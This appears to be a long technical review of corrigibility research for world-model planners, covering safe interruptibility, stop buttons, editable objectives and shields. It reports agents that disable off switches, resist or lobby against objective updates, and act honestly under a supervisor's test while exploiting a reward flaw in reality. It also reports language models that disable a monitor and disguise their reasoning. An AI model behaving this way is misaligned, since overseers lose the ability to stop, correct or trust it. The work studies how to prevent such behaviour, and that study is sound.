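In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, carrying earns an average of 1 without these interruptions and 0.5 with them, which is less than sorting earns. The robot learns only that work outside often earns nothing, so it stays inside and sorts boxes, although carrying is the more important job.

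Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the logs probably introduces a bias of its own. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot on a shortcut only when somebody is standing in the way, which happens in 30 of 100 runs. Without those runs, the log contains only 70 quick trips with nobody in the way, so the planner learns that the shortcut is always clear.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behavior, so that it doesn't look like a fact about the world. While a person is interrupting it, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still:

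$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent has learned and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy. $I(s)$ is how strongly state $s$ calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and $\theta_t$ is an upper limit on the chance that the interruption takes effect. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Yudkowsky says more simply in *Interruptibility* that interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid interruptions.

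Whether an algorithm meets this standard can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value $Q$ of each action in each state. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move their estimate toward these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

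The factor $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action that followed, $a_{\text{next}}$. In the rain example, Q-learning values going outside at about 1, because the best action there is carrying boxes. Sarsa values it at about 0.5, because half the time the next action was a forced shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action its own policy would have chosen next.

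Orseau and Armstrong prove a somewhat weaker version of the property for an idealized planner that learns a model of its world and plans with it. No computer could run this planner, but it would eventually do well in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They present this planner as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It contradicts the claim that intelligence alone produces resistance, but not the warehouse calculation, which is about a planner that counts the stop among the consequences of its plan.

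The guarantee holds only if the button sometimes fails, because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation never learns what would have happened next. The limit $\theta_t$ therefore has to start below 1 and rise toward it. For the idealized planner, Orseau and Armstrong use $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. After a million steps, a press would still fail about 7% of the time. Holding the button down for three steps would reduce the chance of failure to about 1 in 2,600, but even a one-step delay might matter in an emergency.

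### What the log records as an action

Whether a latent planner can foresee a stop also depends on how its training data record actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner for a robot arm. It was trained on videos of an arm under human control, including failed attempts. Each action in the data is the change in the gripper's position and state from one frame to the next. If somebody had cut the power during a recording, the data would record movements of size zero. The world model would learn what zero movement looks like, but it wouldn't learn that commands sometimes have no effect. When the planner later simulated a plan, every movement in it would succeed.

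In the data for *RoboJEPA*, Zholus and colleagues record some actions as changes in the robot's state and others as the commands the robot received. In the command format, a stopped arm appears as commands that produce no movement, and a capable model could learn where that tends to happen. The format therefore affects whether the planner can predict a shutdown, though they presumably chose it for unrelated reasons.

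Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the general version of this problem, in which an agent's executed actions can differ from the ones it selected. They trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the route. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random, so the agent has trouble reaching the goal.

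| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, learning from the action it intended next | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, learning from the action that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward. None of the four algorithms behaved well in both worlds, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them. An agent that fails to account for its supervisor's interventions also fails to account for damage it does to itself.

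Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm can get both cases right if its designers choose how to record each kind of change. For a robot arm, the designers would record zero movement when a person stops it and the original command when a motor fails. The planner would then learn to protect its motors but not to avoid its supervisor. The designers would have to tell the two cases apart, which would be difficult if supervisors often stop the arm because a motor is failing.

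### Agents that ignore or anticipate changes to themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) find the same trade-off in agents that can alter their own programs. An "ignorant" agent evaluates a plan as if its present policy will choose all its later actions. A "realistic" agent predicts what it will actually do after a change to its program. Both judge the results by their current utility function.

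Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent assigns a plan the same value whether or not the plan alters the agent. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent an alteration, but it may also damage itself by accident. In one of their examples of self-modification, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. A realistic agent would steer around the rock, but it would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function.

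LeCun's planning formula makes a planner ignorant of shutdown by default, because the planner searches over the actions $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$ as though it were certain to carry them all out. It becomes realistic about shutdown only if its world model predicts that its actions no longer move the robot once somebody has pressed the button.

According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), an agent whose decisions people can override will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about those overrides. For example, if the supervisor nearly always stops the robot on the shortcut, a planner that knows this takes the longer route and finishes more jobs. Developers who judge planners by how many jobs they finish would tend to prefer the planner that foresees stops, perhaps without realizing that it also has a reason to prevent them.

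### Planning in a model without the button

Designers can also let the agent learn about the button and keep that knowledge out of its planning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an agent that chooses its actions in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, where pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent. The agent then performs the chosen action in the real world, unless a separate mode switch has changed to "stop":

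$$\pi(s, m) = \begin{cases} \pi^*_{\text{plan}}(s) & \text{if } m = \text{go} \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m = \text{stop} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi^*_{\text{plan}}$ is the best policy in the inaccurate model. The switch $m$ changes to "stop" after a press, after a time limit in case the supervisors can no longer act, or when the agent's predicted utility rises above a set maximum, which could mean the agent is becoming too powerful.

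In this model, the warehouse robot loses nothing by leaving the button alone and loses 0.5 by blocking it. It therefore leaves the button alone at any press probability, without a compensation term or a second search. Holtman argues that the agent's goals apply only inside the planning model, which has no stop switch. Holtman is replying to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that the switch stands in the way of its goals. The reply is convincing as long as the planning model stays separate from everything else the agent knows, and Holtman lists several ways an incentive to interfere could remain.

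One problem is that the people in the planning model still react to the agent. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening people to make them help it. Using its model of human psychology, the agent may predict that threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button, even though the button does nothing in the planning model. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, a similar design led the modeled people to attack the agent physically because their controls didn't work. An agent might then prepare for a fight that real people would have no reason to start, because their button works.

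A planner that sees no function in the button may also take it apart for its materials, as an agent with a compensation term might. Holtman suggests placing the agent's control terminal far from its factory and supplying scrap metal that is easier to get near the factory. In the warehouse, this means mounting the button where the robot has no reason to drive or stack anything.

Holtman suggests protecting the agent's own computer, which contains the stop switch, with sensors that detect intruding objects and a penalty 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering. Tampering would then lose the agent more on average than it could gain, even with a 99% chance of escaping detection. But a penalty this large gives the agent a reason to build defenses around the protected area, which could endanger people nearby. Holtman therefore adds a decoy, a less protected button that earns the agent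 more reward than tampering could. An agent that discovers how to fool the sensors should press the decoy first, which shuts the agent down. The agent doesn't foresee the shutdown because its planning model leaves it out.

Holtman's stop switch has no effect on other machines that the agent has built, and Holtman regards the problem of stopping those as unsolved.

Like the compensated robot whose supervisor switched it off every day at noon, a blind planner also doesn't prepare for scheduled stops. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m., and they think this may require "a completely different solution". Designers could perhaps include the nightly stop in the planning model as an event that happens whatever the robot does, and leave out stops that depend on people's decisions. The robot would then prepare for the nightly stop but see no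 way to postpone it.

### How far existing planners look ahead

A predicted stop affects a plan only if the stop and its consequences fall within the planning horizon, and existing latent planners have short horizons. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on four-second clips at four frames per second, or 15 movements per clip, and was trained to build on its own predictions for only two steps. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it needs about 16 seconds to compute each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates images of the future.

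V-JEPA 2-AC needs two intermediate pictures from its operators, as well as a picture of the final result, to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. It works toward the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. At 16 seconds of computing per action, the 18 steps take nearly five minutes. People therefore do the long-range planning, and the machine only works out how to get from one picture to the next. Such a system could hardly decide to park a pallet in an aisle before starting on a delivery. The pauses between actions also give people plenty of time to intervene.

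This is changing as models grow. Zholus and colleagues varied the planning horizon for harder tasks. In their simulated kitchens, tasks that involved moving objects required the planner to look beyond the immediately best movement, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters succeeded. Blocking an aisle would also require looking ahead, since it takes the robot away from its goal at first. They also had their models predict a full minute of a simulated robot's future, and the larger models' predictions stayed closer to what actually happened.

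Suppose the warehouse job takes 60 seconds and the cost for distance to the goal falls evenly from 10 to 0 as the robot approaches. A planner that looks four seconds ahead can expect to reduce the cost by 0.67. If the press probability of 0.2 is spread evenly over the minute, the chance of a press in the next four seconds is about 0.015. The possibility of a stop therefore lowers the planner's expected progress by at most 0.01, far less than the 0.5 that blocking the aisle adds to the cost. If the supervisor is already reaching for the button and the press probability over the next four seconds is 0.9, the expected loss rises to as much as 0.6, and the planner would interfere if it could do so in that time. A short horizon therefore keeps the planner from acting well in advance to prevent a stop, but it doesn't keep the planner from evading one at the last second.

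Holtman considers a short horizon useful for safety because the agent won't develop new abilities that would help it only later. Its objective can also be wrong about the distant future without creating immediate danger, and people could exploit its shortsightedness if they ever had to fight it. But a planner that plans only a few seconds ahead can't do much without people to guide it, so researchers are looking for ways around this limit.

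### How long-range incentives return

One way to overcome a short horizon is to add an estimate of everything that comes after it:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $C(s_t)$ is the cost at each step of the plan, and $V(s_T)$ is the estimated cost from the last planned state onward. In LeCun's design, the critic supplies this estimate. The planner still searches only $T$ steps ahead, but it now tends to choose plans that end in states that have led to low costs in the past.

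The critic described earlier learned to estimate a later cost of 2, because supervisors had stopped a fifth of the robot's past jobs. Suppose the aisle was open in all of those past jobs, and that in a few other jobs a worker had left a pallet in the aisle and the robot always finished. The critic then estimates a later cost of 2 when the aisle is open and 0 when it is blocked. If a pallet is nearby, pushing it into the aisle takes only a few seconds, adds 0.5 for effort, and lowers the estimated later cost by 2. The planner doesn't have to predict what the supervisor will do, because the critic's estimate already includes the effect of supervisors.

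The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa also matters for LeCun's planners, which could have strong or weak long-range incentives depending on which critic their designers choose. LeCun's critic learns from the costs that actually followed each state, as Sarsa does, so its estimates include the effects of past stops. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, aims to improve planners that only measure the distance to the goal over a limited horizon. Its cost comes from a relative of Q-learning that estimates how well the best actions in the logs would do. If the logs record a stop as an action of standing still, such a critic should treat it as a poor choice that the robot can avoid by acting differently. It would then be less likely to rate the places where stops happened as bad.

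Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, learn a long-range cost without rewards, for a planner that looks five steps ahead. They train a network to estimate how many steps separate two states, using the order of states in recorded demonstrations:

$$d(z_i, z_j) \approx j - i \qquad \text{for } i < j \text{ in the same run}$$

In a task where the planner pushes a block into position, the rank correlation between this estimate and the true number of steps was 0.95, compared with 0.65 for ordinary distance between representations. With the learned cost, the planner succeeded in every attempt to navigate between two rooms, up from 97.4% for an earlier model. But a cost that ranks long-range progress well is not always a good guide to the next movement. In the block-pushing task, the planner succeeded in 69% of attempts with the learned cost and 86% with ordinary distance, mostly because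 of errors after it had touched the block.

Their demonstrations come from experts whom no supervisor interrupts. Suppose designers trained a similar cost on whole warehouse runs in which supervisors often paused the robot for 20 steps outside their office. Every state before the pause would then seem 20 steps farther from the dock. The planner would learn to go around the office, much as the robot in the rain example learned to stay indoors.

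Planners can also plan further ahead by working at several levels. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second world model that predicts the result of a whole chunk of movements in one step. This model makes fewer predictions to cover the same time, so errors accumulate less, and there are fewer possible plans to search. *H-JEPA* (2026) reports that planning with several levels works better than planning with one and takes a fraction of the computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a version with four levels, in which a step covers 5 time steps of the environment at the lowest level and 40 at the highest. A five-step plan would therefore cover 25 time steps at the lowest level and 200 at the highest.

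The standard search starts from 25 to 800 random plans at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these rounds with a network that proposes good plans directly. If such methods work on real robots, people can't count on slow computation to give them time to intervene.

LeCun intended his agents to work this way. *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes his proposal as learning to predict the world on several levels and timescales. In the conversation with Manyika, he explains that higher levels predict farther ahead because they leave out detail.

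The simplified model may or may not still include the button. A high-level model that represents only which crate is on which dock can't predict a stop. But these models learn to keep information that improves their predictions, and frequent stops have a large effect on where crates end up. A planner would therefore be more likely to foresee stops in a warehouse where supervisors often intervene than in one where they rarely do.

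### Stops that don't depend on the planner

A planner that foresees a stop can resist it only if some available action would make the stop less likely or less effective. Factories limit those actions by keeping the emergency stop separate from the robot's software. Pressing the button typically opens an electrical circuit that the motors need for power. Spring-loaded brakes, which need current to stay open, then clamp the joints. A broken wire also opens the circuit and stops the robot. In some designs the controller has a moment to slow the robot before the power goes off, but it can't keep the power on.

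This kind of stop works regardless of what the cost function contains, but the robot still has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button, as in the warehouse example.

The layout of the workplace can make interference impossible or not worth the effort. An arm bolted to a table can't block an aisle or tamper with a button beyond its reach. For a mobile robot, designers can install several buttons. If the warehouse had five, each in a different aisle, blocking all of them would take effort worth 2.5, more than the 2 that the robot expects to lose by leaving them alone. Blocking only four would achieve little if the supervisor could walk to the fifth. If much more were at stake in the job, though, blocking all five aisles with pallets would again be worth the effort.

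Some industrial robots, at least during setup and testing, move only while a person holds down an enabling switch. Blocking an aisle to keep people away would therefore stop the robot. Instead, it has an incentive to keep the person holding the switch, perhaps by appearing to work normally. Holtman's time limit also stops the agent without anyone having to reach a button.

An emergency stop is not independent of the planner if its signal has to pass through something the planner controls. If a wireless button sends a message that the robot's own computer has to receive and obey, the robot could drive out of range or ignore the message. Cutting the power may also leave a danger in place, such as a load hanging over a walkway or a forklift that runs on software the robot wrote. A supervisor who knows this may hesitate to press the button. If the planner runs on a computer network, switching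 off one machine may not stop the programs the planner has started on others.

A planner that can't tamper with its stop mechanism can also influence whether the mechanism is used. Langlois and Everitt tested this with a supervisor who first simulates an agent's behavior. The agent can do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward function, which always adds 1 to its reward. If it exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3 instead of the 2 it would earn for honest work.

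In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that did the task honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning a reward of 3. A planner could find the same plan by search if its world model included the supervisor's test. Q-learning, which ignores interventions, produced agents that exploited the flaw in both the simulation and reality, so the supervisor stopped them every time. Langlois and Everitt consider those agents arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

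## Whether the objective can be changed once the agent is running

When a supervisor catches a robot exploiting a flaw in its reward, someone has to stop the robot, repair the objective, and put the robot back to work under the repaired version. Requiring a robot to accept a changed objective is different from requiring it to accept shutdown, and LeCun seems to have contradicted himself on whether such a change should be possible.

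### Immutable for the agent, editable by its owners

In his 2022 paper, LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". He had argued almost the opposite three years earlier, in the exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a mechanism for adding new terms to the objective, and he expected AI systems to be easier to control than people "because we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function".

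The two positions are consistent if "immutable" means that the agent and its learning algorithms can't change the objective but its owners can. Firmware often works this way, since ordinary programs can't overwrite it but a technician with the right key can. LeCun's reason for the rule supports this reading, because he wants to prevent drift, and an engineer who installs a tested new term isn't causing it. But he makes no explicit exception for owners and doesn't describe a procedure for authorized changes.

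He may have had another route in mind, in which handlers train the critic. In 2019 he wanted part of the objective to be trainable so that handlers could teach a machine to behave, and in the 2022 design that part is the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. However, the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so if that cost is wrong, improving the critic only makes it predict the wrong cost more accurately. For example, a handler can teach a robot that blocking an aisle leads to a scolding, but this changes its behavior only if the intrinsic cost already has a term for being scolded.

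Owners therefore need to be able to edit the intrinsic cost itself. In LeCun's design, they would also have to update the memory, which holds costs computed with the old function; the critic, which has learned from those costs; and the fast policies, which imitate plans chosen using the old function. Otherwise, the old objective will continue to influence what the agent does.

A planner that can't rewrite its own cost function may still be able to mislead the people who can, or keep them away.

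### When a coming edit counts as a loss

Suppose the warehouse robot can move one crate an hour for eight hours, and eight crates are on the shelves. It receives a penalty of 1 for every crate that isn't on dock A at the end of the day. The operator plans to change the target to dock B at noon, with the same penalty per crate. The robot can prevent the change, for instance by parking where the update signal doesn't reach, but the effort adds 0.5 to its penalty.

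| What happens at noon | Total under the old cost | Total under the new cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator changes the cost, robot then takes crates from the shelves | 4 | 4 |
| Operator changes the cost, robot then takes crates from dock A | 8 | 4 |
| Operator switches the robot off | 4 | 8 |
| Robot has prevented the change | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The robot plans its morning using the old cost, so it prevents the change. If the corrected robot would remove the crates from dock A, the correction is twice as bad as a shutdown under the old cost, because it also undoes the morning's work. The robot then has a reason to get itself switched off before noon, or to stack the crates on dock A so that they are hard to move. Byrnes lists preventing outside changes to an AI's desires among the things that would help it achieve almost any goal.

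This calculation assumes that the robot predicts how it will behave under the new cost. By default, LeCun's planning formula accounts for neither edits nor shutdowns. It predicts eight crates on dock A and a total of 0, even if the operator has announced the change. A world model can learn about a power cut more easily than an edit, because a power cut changes what follows from a command, whereas an edit changes only which commands the planner issues.

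A planner that works at several levels could learn to account for changes to its goal. Its high-level model might learn from logs what usually happens after the planner decides to work at dock A all day. If operators often changed the goal to dock B at noon, the model would predict that some crates end up on dock B.

Even then, the edit matters to the planner only if it falls within the planning horizon. If the robot takes its afternoon crates from the shelves, a planner that looks 15 minutes ahead never expects to lose more than a quarter of a crate, which is too little to justify the effort of preventing the edit. A planner that looks two hours ahead would start to interfere at about half past ten.

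### Scoring the future by the present objective

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two ways to score a future in which the objective changes:

$$\sum_t R(s_t;\, \theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t R(s_t;\, \theta_{\text{now}})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the objective in force at time $t$, and $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the present one. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with an objective that rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the objective. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

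An agent that scores each future step by the objective in force at that step does best by turning on both rewards and collecting everything. An agent that judges every future by its present objective has no reason to do that. But if it foresees that the user will change its objective from rocks to diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its objective won't change, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

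This result depends on the objective being private, meaning that its content affects the world only through what the agent does. If people or other machines can read the objective, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The paper also considers an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants, as in an assistance game. This agent would go to the user as soon as possible, but it might value information too highly and forcefully interrogate people about their preferences.

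### The parts that already change

Operators routinely change a planner's task, for instance by loading a new goal image, but designers still have to decide which image the planner uses when it scores future states by their distance from the goal. If it uses whatever image is loaded at the time, a robot that can influence its operator can improve its score by getting them to load a picture of the warehouse as it already is. If it uses the present image, the robot can improve its score by keeping that image loaded. The two versions produce the same plans as long as nobody changes the image, so tests on single jobs would not reveal which one the designers had built.

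The configurator's control over the weights is a more serious problem for LeCun's safety case. In his formula for the cost, the intrinsic terms $IC_i$ are immutable, but the configurator sets their weights $u_i$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. Because guardrails are intrinsic terms, the formula as written lets the configurator, which is part of the agent, lower a guardrail's weight or set it to zero.

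LeCun warns that "a complex modulation of the Intrinsic Cost" could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that implement safety guardrails. He therefore suggests changing only the weights of the intrinsic terms and keeping more flexible adjustments for the critic.

Even if a guardrail function is immutable, changing its weight can break the guarantee that the robot will stop when asked. Suppose the penalty for carrying on after a stop request is 15 and the penalty for leaving the job unfinished is 10, so the robot stops. If the configurator halves the guardrail's weight, the penalty for carrying on falls to 7.5 and the robot carries on, even though it still measures disobedience in the same way.

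How likely this is depends on how the configurator learns, and LeCun leaves open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals. If designers trained it to finish jobs quickly, it would tend to lower the weight of anything that slowed the robot down. If they trained it to reduce the total cost, it could set every weight to zero.

Designers could stop the configurator from changing the guardrail weights. They would also have to limit the other weights, because doubling the task's weight has the same effect on the robot's choices as halving the guardrail's. They would have to limit the critic's estimates as well, because these go into the same sum, and an estimate that is too low by 15 would cancel a penalty of 15. A hard constraint would avoid all three problems, as long as the configurator couldn't switch it off.

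### A fixed shell around a replaceable objective

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proposes an agent with two reward functions. The first, called the container reward function, is meant to stay the same for the agent's whole life. At each step, it looks up the second, called the payload reward function, which authorized people can replace through an input terminal to close loopholes, set new goals or make the agent switch itself off.

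On its own, this arrangement would give the agent a reason to manipulate people into uploading a payload with enormous rewards. Holtman expects penalties for manipulation to have loopholes, so the container instead applies the compensation term from utility indifference whenever the payload changes.

The lowest total the robot with two docks can reach in an afternoon is 0 under the old cost and 4 under the new one. When the operator makes the change, the container subtracts 4 from the robot's total, so the lowest total is 0 with or without the change. Preventing the change would only add 0.5 to that total.

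Holtman tested the design in the simulated car factory, replacing the button that ended petrol car production with an upload. The agent again did not lobby for a delay. A second version of the factory exposed a weakness in how the agent calculates the compensation. The agent imagines a future in which it keeps pursuing the old payload after the upload. People in that future see the factory still making petrol cars and conclude that the terminal is broken. After three steps, they attack the factory and disable the machinery for petrol cars.

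This makes the old payload look less valuable than it would have been without an upload, so the compensation is too small and the agent has a reason to delay the upload. The agent lobbied when one step of lobbying could delay people by 0.4 to 0.8 steps, but not when it could delay them by less than 0.4 steps or by at least 1. Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears in more powerful agents, but a machine that gained influence gradually would have to pass through the range where it lobbies.

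In a forum discussion of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, a reader describes the same problem more generally. People who use a terminal and see no effect will try to fix the robot, so an agent that plans as if the terminal does nothing has a reason to avoid situations where people use it.

Like other compensated agents, this one plans as though its objective will never change. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies until a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know that the subsidies are failing. The agent also resembles a project team that is not allowed to spend its budget on lobbying against cancellation. Holtman argues that this blindness keeps upper management in control.

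As in Holtman's stop-button simulations, the agent neglects equipment that only its next objective would need, unless its current reward penalizes this. People who expect to change an agent's objective therefore have to specify in advance which equipment it should maintain.

### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused the change

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, also aims to make an agent accept new goals, and treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. Its method converts almost any existing goal into one that accepts updates, without requiring the agent to predict how well it would do under the new goal.

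As with a stop request, the agent can refuse an update at no cost and gets a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting it. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, but Hudson sets that reward equal to the long-run value of the action under the original goal $G$, as if the agent had refused, plus the bonus:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $a_0$ is the version of an action that refuses updates, $a_1$ is the version that accepts them, and $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the long-run value of the refusing version in state $s$. The last factor is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. In the example of the robot with two docks, suppose the corrected version of the robot would take crates from dock A, and the bonus is 0.1.

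| Robot's choice | Original cost | Transformed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the update channel open and refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the update channel open and accept | 8 | −0.1 |
| Block the update channel and refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block the update channel and accept | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the transformed goal, accepting an update becomes the agent's best choice instead of its worst, and blocking one still wastes effort. Hudson proves that the agent has no reason to avoid updates and that, until one arrives, it achieves its original goal as well as it did before. The transformed goal also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. Because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, it can't increase that reward by tampering with its goal.

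The proof that performance doesn't suffer assumes that the world reacts to the agent's actions, not to its goal. This resembles the requirement that the objective be private. Holtman needs a similar condition, which still lets people read the payload at the terminal but not inside the agent's own computer. Hudson expects violations in practice to be mostly favorable, because people will probably cooperate more with an agent that accepts correction.

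The transformation changes little for a planner that can't foresee edits, since its ordinary search already scores plans as though its goal will last. It matters more for a planner that has learned to predict edits, and designers would then have to teach that planner what happens when it refuses an update. Hudson suggests that during training, even actions that accept updates should sometimes leave the goal unchanged.

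The transformation also covers only designated channels. The agent keeps its original reasons to prevent every other kind of interference, so a robot that accepts updates from the operator's console might still keep people away from its power cable. A button that cuts the power is hard to designate, because the method depends on the agent being able to refuse. For agents that the original agent builds, Hudson adds a separate penalty for creating any that don't accept correction, but this requires a list of the actions that would create them.

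Hudson also points out that an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone requests an update, and that people who control the channel could use it to serve private interests.

### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson first trained small neural networks to cross a grid to a goal with a reward of 32. On the way, they had to pass a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. They could refuse the request, or first push a button that disabled the tile. Hudson trained 64 networks with each kind of reward.

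| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward, refusal impossible | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Transformed reward | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the networks that couldn't refuse requests disabled the tile that sent them, much as the warehouse robot with a strong guardrail blocks the aisle. With the transformed reward, the networks accepted nearly all the requests the tile sent.

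The results for the extra rewards are harder to interpret. A network that earns 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should accept every request, and should even keep stepping back onto the tile until one arrives, but these networks mostly refused and went on to the goal. Their training had started with actions that refuse requests, and the later training was probably too short to change this behavior. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large rewards for shutdown are harmless, or that they can't produce acceptance.

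A second grid tested a change of goal. The agent earned a reward for picking any fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed reward accepted an update in 95% to 98% of evaluations, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents that couldn't refuse updates received one in only 30% to 65% of evaluations, because they learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well as those with the transformed reward when fruit was plentiful, accepting one in 96% of evaluations, but only 74% when it was scarce.

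Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. Hudson gave each model 64 programming problems that it could solve only by cheating on the tests and instructed it to cheat, warning that a monitor would read its reasoning and that its code wouldn't run if the monitor detected the plan. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. This fell to 1% with a prompt describing the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning, nearly all of which had come from Kimi-K2.5, fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about 90% of the time, as instructed.

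This last result is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop from 73% to 1% could just mean that they followed this instruction. Hudson expects training models on the transformed reward to make the behavior more robust than prompting does, but has not yet tested this on language models.

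## What tests of planners and language models show

Calculations about the warehouse robot show what a planner would do if its predictions were right and its search found the best plan. Only experiments can show whether real planners meet those conditions. In 2026, two robotics teams tested whether planners with learned world models stay within safety limits, and other researchers tested whether language models stop when asked.

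### Keeping a planner within physical limits

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that parks simulated vehicles using overhead camera images. The planner had three tasks, with 96 scenarios for each: parking a car, parking a tractor with a trailer, and parking a car in a photorealistic copy of a real parking lot. A run was unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, for the tractor with a trailer, jackknifed.

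The planner uses LeWorldModel, a world model that LeCun helped develop. Because this model predicts abstract representations, Kim and colleagues trained two more networks to extract physical information from it. One converts a predicted future into a path on the ground, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current image.

A shield then checks each proposed path one step at a time. It accepts a step only if the vehicle could brake to a stop afterward without violating a limit. If a step fails, the planner falls back on the last plan that passed.

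The predicted path can be wrong, so the shield also needs a margin for error. Kim and colleagues set this margin with a technique called conformal prediction. They compared predicted and actual motion on 1,000 drives kept out of training and noted the largest error in each drive, scaled so that errors at different distances were comparable. The margin is the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors. The shield widens every predicted path by this margin and requires the whole widened path to stay within the limits. If a new drive resembles the earlier ones, its actual path has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the widened one.

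The table gives the share of runs in which the vehicle parked correctly without breaking a limit.

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty in the cost | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Shield switched off | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield without error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The planner in the top row is closest to LeCun's formula. It predicts the vehicle's clearance along each path and adds a large penalty if the clearance is negative. It was unsafe in 87 of 288 runs. The planner with the full shield had no unsafe runs, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1%. Without the error margin, some runs with the car and the trailer became unsafe again.

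Kim and colleagues point out that a finite penalty doesn't guarantee that a planner will stay within a limit. But a larger penalty probably wouldn't have helped much here, because a planner that wrongly predicts a clear path also predicts no penalty.

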